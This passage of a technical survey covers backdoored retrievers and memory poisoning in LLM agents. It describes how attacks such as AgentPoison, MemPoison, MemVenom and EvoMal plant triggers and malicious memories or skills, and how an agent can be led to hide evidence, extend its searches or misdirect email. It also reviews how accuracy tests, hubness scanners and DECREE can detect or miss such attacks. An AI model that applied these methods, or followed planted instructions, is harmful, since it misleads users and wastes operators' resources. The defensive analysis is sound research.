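These triggers probably transfer between encoders because the planted records contain the trigger too. The victim's encoder processes both the triggered query and the planted records, and most encoders place two texts closer together if they share an unusual phrase. A Phantom passage instead relies on an optimised string that matches the trigger through the peculiarities of one encoder, which probably explains why a passage made for Contriever never reached the top five results of DPR or ANCE.

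The trigger also works after some rewording. When GPT-3.5 rephrased it but kept its meaning, retrieval still succeeded for 66.0% of the driving queries and 85.1% of the health-records queries. The five open embedding models all date from 2023 or earlier, so these tests provide little evidence about transfer to newer ones.

### Why a trigger lasts through a whole search

AgentPoison attacks agents that retrieve examples to guide an action. In agentic search, a language model searches repeatedly and writes each new query based on what it has found. Xu and colleagues attack such a system by supplying only its retriever, leaving the language model, its instructions and the corpus unchanged.

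In round $t$, the language model reads the user's question $Q$ and everything it has found so far, then writes a new query $q_t$. The retriever receives the question and the new query together, with a separator between them:

$$x_t = [\,Q\,;\,q_t\,]$$

A trigger in the user's question is therefore part of every retrieval input, whatever the language model decides to search for.

This persistence depends on a design that Xu and colleagues took from an existing system, Agentic-R. If a system sent only $q_t$ to the retriever, the trigger would disappear unless the language model copied it into the new query. The model would probably copy a name or a topic, but probably not a pair of hash signs, one of the three triggers in the study. The results for such a trigger may not apply to search agents that discard the original question.

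Retrieved text can also keep a backdoor active. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, put the backdoor in the agent's language model instead of its retriever. The attacker's server returns text containing the trigger words, and the model repeats them in its replies, so the backdoor stays active even when the user's later messages don't contain them.

A persistent trigger isn't enough for the attack to succeed in every round. Each new query changes which genuine passages score well, so the attacker's choice faces different competitors. Xu and colleagues therefore trained the backdoor on inputs from successive rounds. With $a_t$ as the passage they wanted to promote in round $t$, the added loss has the form

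$$L_a = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{e^{s(x_t,a_t)/\tau}}{\sum_{d}e^{s(x_t,d)/\tau}}$$

where $d$ runs over the passages in competition, including $a_t$, and $\tau$ is the temperature. Training combines this with the ordinary loss on clean inputs. The attack's effect depends on how the attacker chooses $a_t$, and Xu and colleagues made that choice in three ways.

### Hiding the evidence

To hide evidence, the researchers chose passages that the original retriever had ranked near the bottom. The language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, searched Wikipedia and received the top three passages in each round. They tested 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from HotpotQA, where questions usually need facts from more than one article.

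The trigger lowered the F1 score of answers by 24.5 to 30.9 points on HotpotQA and by 18.8 to 25.6 points on TriviaQA. These figures compare triggered and clean questions on the same backdoored retriever, across two retrievers and three triggers ("author", "how" and the hash signs). Scores on clean questions stayed close to those of the original retrievers. Xu and colleagues attribute the larger drop on HotpotQA to its need for several pieces of evidence.

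The triggered scores were still about 25 to 27 on HotpotQA and 47 to 52 on TriviaQA. A language model can answer some questions from what it learned in training, and it can sometimes find the evidence in a later round. Hiding passages therefore does the most harm on questions the model can't answer from its training, such as those about recent events or private documents.

In some of Xu and colleagues' example searches, the agent answered the clean question after one or two rounds, but on the triggered version it used all five permitted rounds and then gave up. In others, it stopped just as early on the triggered version but gave a wrong answer. A user would notice that the agent had given up, but might not notice that an answer was wrong.

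For these tests, the researchers inserted the trigger into the questions. They also tested 90 unmodified questions per dataset that already contained "author", allowing the agent at most three searches. On these questions, F1 was 30.9 to 34.7 points lower than with the original retrievers on HotpotQA and 13.9 to 15.8 points lower on TriviaQA. With the E5 retriever, the number of exactly correct HotpotQA answers fell from 39 to 11.

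With so few questions, the size of the effect is uncertain, but a fall from 39 correct answers to 11 is far too large to be due to chance. The trigger word appears in 0.8% of the questions in TriviaQA and 3.0% of those in MuSiQue, another question-answering dataset, so it isn't especially rare.

### Returning one document in every round

In the second attack, $a_t$ was always the article about Pavia Cathedral. Even though the queries changed between rounds, the article stayed in the top three in every round for 99.8% to 100% of triggered questions. It ranked first in more than 99.7% of all rounds.

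F1 fell by 22.5 to 30.1 points, about as much as when the attacker promoted irrelevant passages. The agent also ran about one more round of search on average, although the attacker hadn't trained for that, and the extra round didn't restore the lost accuracy.

The article sometimes seems to have supplied the wrong answers. It mentions Leonardo da Vinci, and the agent gave his name when asked about a Mexican racing driver and about the American president's helicopter. Xu and colleagues caution that such examples don't prove where the answers came from. They chose these cases as illustrations, so the examples also don't show how often this happens. If the explanation is right, an attacker could look for an existing document containing a name they want to spread instead of writing one, but they would have little control over which questions the agent answered with that name.

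### Making the search longer

The third attack is meant to keep the agent searching. The attacker collects completed searches and trains a separate model to predict whether a passage will lead the agent to stop. Passages from the last round of each search serve as examples of stopping, and those from earlier rounds as examples of continuing. The attacker then uses this model, which isn't part of the finished retriever, to choose the passages that the backdoor will promote.

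Xu and colleagues trained three versions of different strength. The strongest mainly promotes passages that the model associates with further searching. The table compares triggered and clean questions on the same retriever and gives the range across the two datasets.

| Strength | Increase in rounds | Increase in text processed | Fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 16.4% to 24.9% | 13.5% to 19.9% | 9.1 to 12.6 points |
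| Medium | 49.5% to 72.3% | 35.3% to 56.0% | 20.4 to 27.1 points |
| High | 78.5% to 87.9% | 81.1% to 86.8% | 24.0 to 28.9 points |

At the highest strength, the average HotpotQA search grew from 2.2 to 4.0 rounds, and the average TriviaQA search from 1.5 to 2.9. Answers took 80% to 126% longer. The longest search lasted 33 rounds, but at most 6 of 1,000 searches exceeded the language model's context limit.

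The stopping model probably isn't responsible for all of the increase. The Pavia Cathedral attack made searches 35% to 59% longer without a stopping model, perhaps because an agent that can't find the evidence keeps searching. Those increases might have been larger if the limit on rounds had been higher. A fairer test of the stopping model would compare it with irrelevant passages under the same limit.

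The total cost to an operator depends on how common the trigger is. If 1% of questions contained it and each required 87% more text, the total would rise by only about 0.9%. An attacker who wanted to exhaust the operator's budget would have to use a common trigger or send many triggered questions. Most attackers would probably find the loss of accuracy on triggered questions more useful.

### When the memory rewrites what it stores

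In agentic search, the attack's influence ends when the agent gives its answer, unless the agent saves what it found. Many agents now keep a long-term memory between sessions. Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker could write records directly into such a memory and that the records would be stored verbatim. In many newer memory systems, a language model instead extracts the important facts from a conversation and rewrites them before storage.

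In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested AgentPoison against three such systems, after adapting it for an attacker who could only talk to the agent. They compared it with their own attack, which they designed to survive the rewriting. The table shows end-to-end success across a personal assistant, a medical agent and a financial agent.

| Memory system | AgentPoison | MemPoison |
|---|---|---|
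| Exact storage | 43% to 72% | 92% to 99% |
| A-Mem | 6% to 31% | 89% to 90% |
| LangMem | 0% to 2% | 77% to 83% |
| Mem0 | 0% to 2% | 91% to 95% |

AgentPoison failed for several reasons. The memory system might drop the trigger because it was unrelated to the rest of the text, reword it, or store the trigger and the harmful content as separate facts. In the last case, a triggered query could retrieve the trigger without the harmful content.

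Wang and colleagues avoid these problems by joining the trigger and the harmful content in a single statement that makes sense only as a whole. They also choose a trigger that resembles the name of a person, place or organisation, because language models tend to copy names exactly. The search still favours triggers that bring queries close together and keep them away from genuine memories. It measures separation with

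$$L_{iso} = \frac{1}{mN}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max\big(0,\ \delta - \lVert E(q_j \oplus t) - c_n\rVert\big)$$

where $q_j \oplus t$ now means the sample text joined to the trigger in such a statement, and $\delta$ is a safety margin. Only clusters closer than $\delta$ add to this loss. A trigger can't make up for being close to one cluster by being very far from the others, as it can with AgentPoison's uniqueness loss.

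The attack never succeeded on Mem0 without the joining statement. Success fell to between 21% and 54% when the loss that brings triggered texts together was removed. The full attack planted one memory among 2,000 genuine ones and worked with seven language models, including GPT-5.4 (85% success) and Claude Opus 4.6 (88%). These results are therefore better evidence about recent agents than the original AgentPoison tests, although each agent was tested on only 100 queries.

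An attacker can also prepare for several memory systems at once. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attack that optimises its text on three combinations of memory system and agent framework. On partly different combinations, the text was still retrieved among the top five results 94% to 97% of the time.

### Triggers in what the agent reads

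A long optimised trigger is of little use against other people if they have to type it, but agents also read web pages, emails and shared documents. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker can hide the trigger in such a document, so that it enters the conversation when a user asks the agent for a summary.

*MemVenom* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to images. It targets web agents that use a screenshot of the current page to search a memory of text and pictures. The trigger is a small visual mark on the page. As in AgentPoison, the attacker optimises the trigger so that screenshots containing it form a compact group away from other screenshots. The attacker then plants the screenshot nearest the centre of that group in the memory, with links to the harmful goal and to an image designed to make the agent prioritise the planted memory.

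The attack achieved up to 99.15% end-to-end success on web agents that used models from the GPT-5 family. An attacker can change the goal without optimising the trigger again, because the goal is stored as a separate item in memory. Zhang and colleagues describe the attack as black-box, meaning the attacker can't see inside the victim's models. But their formula for the trigger uses the retrieval system's image encoder, so the attacker would need that encoder or a good substitute. The attacker must also get the mark onto a page the agent visits.

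A trigger can also enter through the tasks an agent learns from. *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (2026) studies agents that turn experience into reusable skills. The attack adds a short trigger to 20 of the agent's practice tasks, and the researchers then test the agent on new tasks with and without the trigger.

### Poisoned memories that need no trigger

Some attacks on memory use no trigger and rely on the agent recalling a planted note during ordinary work, so the note has to be relevant to what the user later asks. In a control test for their triggered attack, Wang and colleagues stored the same harmful content without the trigger. The memory systems kept it in 87% to 100% of attempts, but it never ranked first for any test query because the queries were about other subjects.

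Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) write such notes in *When Agents Remember Too Much*. In one example, the attacker sends an email claiming that a colleague's address has changed. The agent stores the claim, recalls it when the user asks to write to that colleague, and sends the message to the attacker. Across five agents and four language models, about 98% of the planted messages entered memory, and about 60% of the attacks changed the agent's later behaviour.

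The note affects only requests that involve the colleague, so the colleague's name could be called a trigger. However, the agent recalls the note for the same reason it would recall a genuine change of address, whereas in AgentPoison and MemPoison the attacker creates an artificial connection between the trigger and queries otherwise unrelated to the planted memory.

| Attack | What activates it | How the planted material enters |
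|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | An optimised phrase | Direct writing to the memory |
| MemPoison | An optimised, name-like trigger | Conversation, or a document the agent reads |
| MemVenom | A mark on a web page | Text and images added to the memory |
| *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* | A short trigger in the task | Tasks from which the agent learns |
| Torres and colleagues | Recall during a related request | Email or calendar invitation |
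| MemoryDojo | Recall in a later session | The result of a tool call |
| EvoMal | Reuse of a stored skill | Skills planted in the agent's library |

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens after an agent reads one poisoned tool result, such as an email. It tracks the planted instruction through later tasks of the same kind, using GPT-5.6-Luna and five memory systems.

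| Memory system | Stored | Recalled in later tasks | Followed in later tasks | Followed after the attacker refined the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% |

How often a system stores the instruction is a poor guide to how much harm the instruction does. Graphiti stored it almost every time but recalled it in only a third of later tasks. Agents that recalled the original version of the instruction followed it at most about a quarter of the time. These rates aren't comparable with those for triggered attacks because they count every later task, not just the ones the attacker chose.

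A trigger seems to help most when an agent has many genuine memories. In longer tests that began with about 50 sessions of harmless conversation, agents followed the planted instruction in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and Letta never did. Yang and colleagues attribute much of the decline to competition from genuine memories. MemPoison's planted memory, by contrast, ranked first for more than 95% of triggered queries even as the number of genuine memories grew from 1,000 to 7,000. This contrast is consistent with the trigger moving queries to a part of the vector space with few genuine memories, though the two studies differ in many other ways.

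Poisoned memories can also multiply. An agent that follows a planted instruction may record what it did, and the new record contains the instruction too. Yang and colleagues found such copies in all five memory systems. *EVOMAL* (2026) reports a stronger version in coding agents that write their own skills. The attacker plants eight skills that contain a conspicuous block of text and malicious code but target no particular kind of task. Six language models copied the block into new skills on 20.3% to 41.8% of tasks, 18.3 to 32.0 percentage points more than in a control test. After 153 tasks, the number of malicious skills had grown to between 4.9 and 9.0 times the original eight. Deleting the planted skills at that point would not remove the agent's own copies.

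## Whether ordinary accuracy tests can reveal a backdoored retriever

A developer choosing a retriever will usually run it on test questions and compare its score with those of other models. Many of the papers that describe backdoors argue that such a test won't expose them. Clop and Teglia, for example, write that a developer who only monitored retrieval scores would not notice their attack. The argument combines four claims:

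- The score is an average over many queries.
- Few of those queries contain the trigger.
- The attacker also trains on clean data, so the retriever still works on clean queries.
- The test corpus doesn't contain the attacker's passage.

The claim about averages is sound, but the published attacks include exceptions to each of the other claims. Some backdoored retrievers behave oddly on clean queries even though their accuracy hardly changes.

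### How far a rare trigger moves the average

Suppose that a share $f$ of the test queries contains the trigger, that accuracy on those queries falls by $d$, and that accuracy on the rest changes by $c$. The average then changes by

$$(1-f)\,c - f\,d$$

If the trigger occurs in 0.5% of queries, accuracy on them falls by 30 points and nothing else changes, the average falls by 0.15 points. Chance alone moves the score much more than that. With true accuracy $p$ and $n$ test queries, the standard error is

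$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

or about 1.5 points for 1,000 queries at 60% accuracy. A fall of 0.15 points would reach two standard errors only with about 427,000 queries, each with a known answer.

Testing the old and new retrievers on the same questions makes the comparison more precise, because only questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference in accuracy. If 10% of 1,000 questions are like that, the standard error of the difference is about 1.0 point, compared with 2.2 points if each retriever is tested on a separate set of 1,000. The trigger's effect is still far too small to detect.

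Even a very large test would not remove the term $c$. Any retraining, honest or not, slightly changes accuracy on clean queries, so a developer who measured a drop of exactly 0.15 points would have no reason to suspect a trigger.

### What backdoors do to clean scores

Attackers try to keep $c$ small by training on clean queries alongside the poisoned ones, as Cheng and colleagues do in their joint objective. The table compares clean-query scores, out of 100, for retrievers with and without a backdoor.

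| Study | Measure | No backdoor | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and colleagues | Top-5 accuracy, Natural Questions | 68.50 | 67.37 |
| | Top-5 accuracy, WebQuestions | 59.50 | 59.74 |
| | Top-5 accuracy, CuratedTREC | 69.88 | 68.88 |
| | Top-5 accuracy, TriviaQA | 70.51 | 71.09 |
| | Top-5 accuracy, SQuAD | 33.48 | 34.06 |
| | Recall at 100, Contriever | 81.49 | 76.93 |
| Clop and Teglia | Precision at 1, NFCorpus | 52 | 51 to 52 |
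| | Precision at 1, HotpotQA | 82 | 82 |
| Xu and colleagues, hidden evidence | Answer F1, HotpotQA, E5 | 55.51 | 53.99 to 55.85 |
| Xu and colleagues, one fixed article | Answer F1, HotpotQA, E5 | 59.41 | 57.04 |
| Xu and colleagues, longer search | Answer F1, HotpotQA | 57.40 | 54.83 to 56.16 |
| Li and colleagues, VenomRACG | Mean reciprocal rank, code | 61.4 | 65.7 to 68.2 |
| Li and colleagues, BadCode with "file" | Mean reciprocal rank, code | 61.4 | 54.3 |

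Most of the changes are small. The largest drop across Long and colleagues' five main datasets is 1.13 points, on a test of about 3,600 questions where each score has a standard error of about 0.8 points.

Clop and Teglia's result is the most awkward for developers, because fine-tuning on poisoned data improved accuracy about as much as they would hope for from clean data. On NFCorpus, precision at 1 (the share of queries for which the top result is relevant) was 0.48 before fine-tuning, 0.52 after fine-tuning on clean data and 0.51 or 0.52 after fine-tuning on poisoned data.

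When Xu and colleagues trained retrievers to hide evidence, F1 on clean questions changed by at most 1.92 points, and the largest change was an increase. Their other two attacks lowered clean F1 in every test, by up to 2.69 points, so those backdoors probably do reduce accuracy. But E5 without a backdoor scored 55.51 on HotpotQA in one of their experiments and 59.41 in another, so a difference in the set-up or the questions evidently changed the score more than any of the backdoors did.

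VenomRACG scored higher than the clean code retriever, but in most settings so did the two older attacks that Li and colleagues tested. This makes it hard to accept their suggestion that VenomRACG's trigger taught the model a clearer boundary between targeted queries and others. The clean model may have had a worse training run, or they may have scored it on a different set of queries.

Clean accuracy does expose some clumsier attacks. BadCode lost 7.1 points with "file" as the target word, and the backdoored Contriever in the table lost 4.6 points of recall, the share of relevant passages found. Dai and colleagues, who edit a retriever for questions known in advance, report a difference of less than one point from the original. This roughly holds for Contriever with one target question, but one measure fell by 5.15 points with 25 target questions, and editing the GTE retriever for a single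 question lowered recall by 3.54 points.

A developer who noticed a drop this large might reject the model even without suspecting a backdoor. An attacker who controls the training can run the test first and release only a version that passes.

### Test questions that do contain the trigger

The trigger isn't always rare. Li and colleagues chose target words that occur in 6.28% ("file"), 7.77% ("given") and 7.99% ("get") of their test queries. If accuracy on the "get" queries fell by 30 points, overall accuracy would fall by 2.4 points. With their 22,176 test queries and an accuracy of 60%, that drop would be about seven standard errors.

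The published scores don't show whether such a drop occurred, because Li and colleagues measured clean accuracy only on queries without the target word. A developer who didn't know the word would have tested on all queries. The actual drop may be well below 30 points, since a planted snippet ranked fifth doesn't displace a correct one ranked first.

Grammatical errors may be an even more common trigger. On Natural Questions, Long and colleagues' backdoored retriever found the right passage in its top five for 67.37% of error-free questions but only 47.89% of questions with errors. If 35% of real queries contain an error, the lower of the two estimates given earlier, the average would be about 60.5%, almost seven points below the score on error-free questions. Some of that gap isn't due to the backdoor, because a clean retriever also does worse on ungrammatical questions, though Long and colleagues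 don't report by how much. A developer who didn't test a clean retriever on the same questions would probably attribute the gap to users' grammar.

Other natural triggers fit the original argument better. The word "author" occurs in 0.8% of TriviaQA questions. The backdoors of Xu and colleagues lowered F1 by about 15 points on real questions containing the word, so the average would fall by about 0.12 points. In MuSiQue, where 3.0% of questions contain the word, the average would fall by about one point if the effect were as large as on HotpotQA. Even a one-point drop is smaller than the standard error of a 1,000-question test.

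### When the attacker's passage is missing

A public benchmark comes with its own corpus, which the attacker usually hasn't touched. If the corpus contains no planted passages, a test on it can't show the retriever returning one. The test may still reveal other effects of the backdoor, depending on how the backdoor works.

Training on false pairs also makes the trigger lower the right passage's score, as in the two-dimensional example at the start. This happens whether or not the planted passage is in the corpus. If it is absent, other passages that lie in the same direction would take its place. Accuracy on triggered queries should therefore fall even on a clean benchmark, if the benchmark contains enough of them.

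The clean-label attack with grammatical errors could leave much less evidence. Its trigger favours only passages that contain errors themselves, so if the corpus has none, the ranking changes little. Testers would then have to add ungrammatical passages to the test corpus to see the backdoor.

The claim about the missing passage is false for the attacks by Xu and colleagues, which promote documents already in the corpus. A developer who tests the retriever on their own documents has the attacker's target among them. The original retrievers never returned the article about Pavia Cathedral in the top three results for the 1,000 clean questions from each dataset. The backdoored retrievers returned it for 18 to 27 questions per dataset (1.8% to 2.7%), almost certainly ones that had nothing to do with the cathedral.

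This leak matters more for detection than the trigger does. A sample of 1,000 TriviaQA questions would contain about eight with the word "author", but roughly 20 others would also return the article. Xu and colleagues don't explain the leak. The search agent may sometimes have written "author" in its own queries, which go to the retriever together with the user's question. For instance, it might have turned "Who wrote...?" into a search for a book's author.

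### Safe retrieval accuracy

Ordinary top-$k$ accuracy asks only whether the right passage is among the first $k$ results. An attacker's passage in one of the other places costs nothing. Long and colleagues therefore also report a stricter measure, safe retrieval accuracy, which counts a query as a success only if the right passage is in the results and none of the attacker's passages are. If $R_k(q_i)$ is the set of top-$k$ results for query $q_i$, $p_i^+$ the right passage and $A$ the set of the attacker's passages, it is

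$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[p_i^+ \in R_k(q_i)\big]\;\mathbf{1}\big[R_k(q_i)\cap A = \varnothing\big]$$

where each $\mathbf{1}$ equals one if the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise.

The two measures differ most for the retriever trained only with hard negatives. These are its results on clean WebQuestions queries, next to those of a clean retriever trained with the usual mixture of wrong passages.

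| Measure | Clean retriever, top 5 | Backdoored, top 5 | Clean retriever, top 50 | Backdoored, top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.50% | 60.24% | 78.49% | 77.81% |
| Safe accuracy | 59.50% | 54.08% | 77.02% | 48.62% |
| Results with an attacker's passage | 0.05% | 14.47% | 1.97% | 40.85% |

The backdoored retriever scores as well as the clean one on ordinary accuracy. Yet it returns an attacker's passage in the top five for about one clean query in seven, and in the top 50 for two in five. For 6.16% of queries, the top five contains both the right passage and an attacker's passage, which counts as a success under ordinary accuracy. For another 8.31%, it contains an attacker's passage but not the right one.

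With the usual mixture of wrong passages, the backdoor is more selective, and accuracy and safe accuracy are nearly equal. On Natural Questions, the backdoored retriever's accuracy was 67.37% and its safe accuracy was 67.06%. Measuring safe accuracy on clean queries would therefore miss this backdoor, though it would reveal a less selective one.

The main problem is that a defender can't calculate this measure, because the formula requires the set $A$ of the attacker's passages. A defender who knew which passages these were would delete them instead of measuring how often they were retrieved. The measure is useful to researchers who planted the passages themselves.

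A defender could approximate it in some cases. Long and colleagues picked their planted passages at random, so a defender who suspected that grammatical errors were the trigger could add errors to some random passages, treat those as $A$ and see how often the retriever returns them. This requires guessing the kind of trigger. A language model could instead judge whether each retrieved passage is relevant to the question. That would catch the article about Pavia Cathedral, but not a passage that answers the question falsely.

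Choosing a different standard measure also helps a little. If a planted passage pushes the correct passage from first place to second, top-5 accuracy doesn't change, but for that query precision at 1 falls from 1 to 0 and the reciprocal rank falls from 1 to 1/2.

### Splitting the score by query word

Since average accuracy hides the trigger's effect, a developer could calculate accuracy separately for the queries that contain each word. For 5,000 words, a threshold of two standard errors would produce more than 100 false alarms. A threshold of four would produce fewer than one on average, and a 30-point fall from 60% would reach it if about 43 queries contained the word. For a word found in 0.5% of queries, the test set would need about 8,600 questions. The test sets that Long and colleagues used for TriviaQA (11,300 questions) and SQuAD (10,600) are large enough, but Natural Questions would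 have only about 18 queries with the word, and CuratedTREC three or four.

Xu and colleagues came close to trying this test when they took 90 natural "author" questions for each dataset, although they knew the word in advance. On HotpotQA with E5, exactly correct answers fell from 39 to 11. That is about five standard errors, so the fall would stand out among thousands of words. On TriviaQA, correct answers fell from 70 to 56, or about 2.3 standard errors. Among 5,000 words, chance alone would produce about 50 falls of that size.

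These comparisons use the original retriever as a reference, and without one the result on TriviaQA is even less clear. "Author" questions are easier than average for the original E5, which scored 82.54 F1 on them and 72.21 on the main set of questions. The backdoored version scored 66.74 on "author" questions and about 72 on clean questions, a gap of less than six points, although the backdoor had lowered its "author" score by almost 16. (The comparison between question sets is rough because the agent could search fewer times on the "author" questions.) Questions containing certain words can be harder or easier even without a backdoor, and a developer who tests only one model can't tell which is responsible for a gap.

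Grouping test queries by the words they contain also won't reveal a trigger that isn't a word. A developer could instead group them by topic or by whether a grammar checker finds mistakes, but each grouping is another guess about the attacker's trigger.

### Comparing results with a trusted retriever

A developer who has a retriever they trust can compare its results with those of the retriever being tested, without knowing the right answers. This removes the main limit on sample size, because few organisations have 100,000 labelled questions, but a busy search service can easily collect that many user queries. A trigger that appears in 0.5% of queries would appear in 500 of them.

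Two models can return different documents even when neither has a backdoor. In the tests by Clop and Teglia, clean fine-tuning raised precision at 5 on NFCorpus from 0.33 to 0.40, so it must have changed many of the top-five lists. Frequent differences are therefore weak evidence of a backdoor. A developer would have to look for words or topics on which the two models' results differ much more than usual, or for documents that one model returns far more often than the other.

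The reference model also has to be free of the same backdoor. If an uploader describes a model as an improved version of a well-known one, the original is the obvious choice. Someone who trains a retriever on data from an outside supplier could compare it with the model before fine-tuning, although the differences would include everything the training was meant to change. A model from an unrelated organisation would disagree more often for reasons unrelated to a backdoor, but is unlikely to react to the same trigger.

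This comparison suits the evidence-hiding attack, which promotes various irrelevant passages, so no single document appears unusually often. The two models' results should still overlap little whenever the trigger is present.

### Counting how often each document appears

An attack that always promotes the same document should make that document unusually common in search results. Some documents are common even without an attack, because in high-dimensional spaces a few points, called hubs, lie close to many others. For image search, *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024) reports that the most common natural hub ranked first for 102 of 25,000 captions, while one crafted image ranked first for more than 21,000.

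If a trigger appeared in 0.5% of queries, a document that ranked first only for those queries would do so for 125 of 25,000. That is close to the figure for the natural hub, so the document would probably be on a list for review without being an obvious outlier. The Pavia Cathedral article should be easier to spot because it also appeared for about 2% of clean questions.

Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Hubness Detector*, turned this kind of counting into a scanner. It runs thousands of sample queries and counts how often each item appears in the top 20 results, giving more weight to higher positions. It then compares each count with the median and also checks whether the item appears for queries on many unrelated subjects. On two image collections of about 5,000 items, each with ten crafted hubs, the ten items the scanner ranked most suspicious included nine of the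 hubs. The 20 most suspicious included all ten, so half of those alerts were false.

Items aimed at one topic were harder to find. Habler and colleagues put ten of them in a collection with 15 harmless hubs that appeared for all kinds of queries. None of the ten reached the top ten of the general scan, but a scan using only queries on the targeted topic found all of them. This suggests that a developer should run the scan separately for each topic, and for each common word if the trigger may be a word that occurs across topics.

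To estimate the number of false alarms, Habler and colleagues scanned a million ordinary web passages from MS MARCO. None scored above 10, whereas the crafted hubs had scored 13 to 17. But those hubs were in the much smaller test collections, so the gap doesn't show how a crafted hub would score among a million passages.

The scanner was built to find crafted items in a corpus when the retriever itself has no backdoor, and in its reported set-up it could miss a backdoor completely. Half of its sample queries were the vectors of random documents and the other half were the centres of document clusters, so no query text passed through the query encoder. Clop and Teglia's attack changes only the query encoder, so the scan would give the same result before and after the attack. A developer testing a retriever for a backdoor would have to use real queries, which the scanner also accepts.

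Even with real queries, an article can have a high count for innocent reasons. An article about the Xbox should appear for most queries that mention the Xbox. An article that appears for every query with the word "author" is much more suspicious, especially if a trusted retriever never returns it. Checking high-count articles against a trusted retriever's results would remove many of the innocent cases.

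### What public benchmarks check

Many developers don't run their own tests and rely on published scores. The best-known source is the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), which ranks models on a public leaderboard. Chung, Kerboua and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining MTEB*, describe how its maintainers try to keep the results trustworthy. By integrity they mean that a score reflects real generalisation and isn't inflated by training on the benchmark's own data. They measure this with a zero-shot score,

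$$z = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{train}}}{n_{\text{total}}}$$

where $n_{\text{total}}$ is the number of datasets in the benchmark and $n_{\text{train}}$ the number that the model was trained on. One well-known model scores 95%. The calculation depends on what the model's makers disclose, and it says nothing about planted behaviour. A backdoored retriever trained on entirely different data would score 100%.

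Some of MTEB's other rules help against tampering. Each result refers to a particular checkpoint, and the leaderboard now takes results from a central repository where others can review them, instead of relying on self-reported figures. A developer can therefore check that the model they download is the one that was tested, but this doesn't help if the tested model already had a backdoor.

Chung and colleagues also note that scores easily change for harmless reasons. Some models expect a short prefix before each query or passage, and the BGE models scored significantly worse than their makers had reported until MTEB added support for these prefixes. A developer who gets a disappointing score will reasonably suspect a wrong setting first.

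Papers in this literature have used BEIR, an older collection of retrieval datasets for testing models on subjects they weren't trained for, mostly to study attacks. Clop and Teglia took their test collections from it, and Dai and colleagues used it to show that their edited retriever still worked. Because BEIR's questions and documents are public, an attacker can run it before uploading a model and choose a trigger that its questions rarely contain. A developer's own query log is harder to prepare for, since the attacker usually can't see it and it contains the names, topics and mistakes that users type.

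## Scanning and repairing retrievers

Accuracy tests miss many backdoors, so a developer may want a tool that looks for them directly. Such tools do four jobs, each requiring different access.

| Task | What the defender needs |
|---|---|
| Decide whether a model has a backdoor | The weights, some ordinary inputs and often a trusted model for comparison |
| Spot a triggered query | A batch of queries, with their vectors or search results |
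| Find a planted passage | The corpus, or the passages retrieved for a query |
| Remove a backdoor | The weights and clean training pairs |

A tool that does one of these jobs well may not help with the others. For example, a scanner can flag a backdoored model without identifying its trigger, and a filter can catch triggered queries without repairing the corrupted weights.

### Why classifier scanners need labels

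Neural Cleanse, a scanner for image classifiers, takes each label in turn and searches for the smallest change that makes the classifier give that label to every image. A backdoor is a shortcut to one label, so the change for that label is much smaller than for the others. A retriever has no labels. The nearest equivalent is the passages in its corpus, but there may be millions of them, and the attacker may not have planted the target passage yet.

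Training a classifier on top of the encoder and scanning that instead is unreliable, as Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) show in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*. They backdoored an image encoder so that triggered images resembled a picture of the digit one, then trained three classifiers on it. Neural Cleanse treats a score above 2 as a sign of a backdoor. The classifier for digits scored 2.18, but the classifiers for everyday objects and traffic signs scored only 1.23 and 1.49, because neither had a label for the digit one. To find the backdoor, a defender would have had to guess the attacker's target and train a classifier with a label for it.

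Another approach is to train a detector on many clean and backdoored models. One such design needs 2,048 of each. Feng and colleagues report that making one backdoored encoder takes 48 hours, so the 2,048 backdoored models alone would take about 11 years of computing.

### Searching for a change that makes all inputs alike

Feng and colleagues' scanner, DECREE, needs no labels. It looks for a small patch that gives unrelated images nearly the same vector. Adding the trigger raised the average cosine similarity between random images from 0.24 to 0.99 on a backdoored encoder, but only from 0.22 to 0.29 on a clean one.

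Let $x_i'$ be image $x_i$ with a patch added, and let the mask $m$ record how much of each pixel the patch replaces. DECREE solves

$$\min \lVert m\rVert_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\cos\big(E(x_i'),E(x_j')\big) > 0.99$$

where $\lVert m\rVert_1$ is the sum of the mask's entries and $N$ is the number of images. Some patch always meets the condition, since covering the whole picture makes all the images identical. The size of the patch is therefore what matters, and DECREE flags an encoder if the patch is smaller than about a tenth of the maximum.

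The scanner found 330 of 333 backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged 2 of 111 clean ones. In a speed test, it took 15 to 20 seconds per encoder. It needs the encoder's weights and some unlabelled images, which don't have to come from the training data.

Feng and colleagues tested DECREE only on image encoders, and they state that it doesn't handle text triggers. Its search adjusts pixel values by small amounts, which can't be done with words because a word can only be replaced by another word. Trying every combination isn't practical either, because a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens gives 27 trillion three-token sequences.

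Even with a way to search over words, the test would be harder to interpret for a text retriever. A clean retriever should react strongly to some words, which is why Phantom can use "Netflix" as a trigger. A short addition that gives unrelated queries similar embeddings is therefore weaker evidence of tampering than a small patch that does the same to unrelated images.

DECREE's condition also applies only to backdoors that cluster triggered inputs together, such as those that always promote the same document. The untargeted version of BadCSE moves each triggered sentence to the negative of its clean vector. Since $\cos(-a,-b)=\cos(a,b)$, the average similarity between sentences doesn't change, so the scanner would not detect the backdoor.

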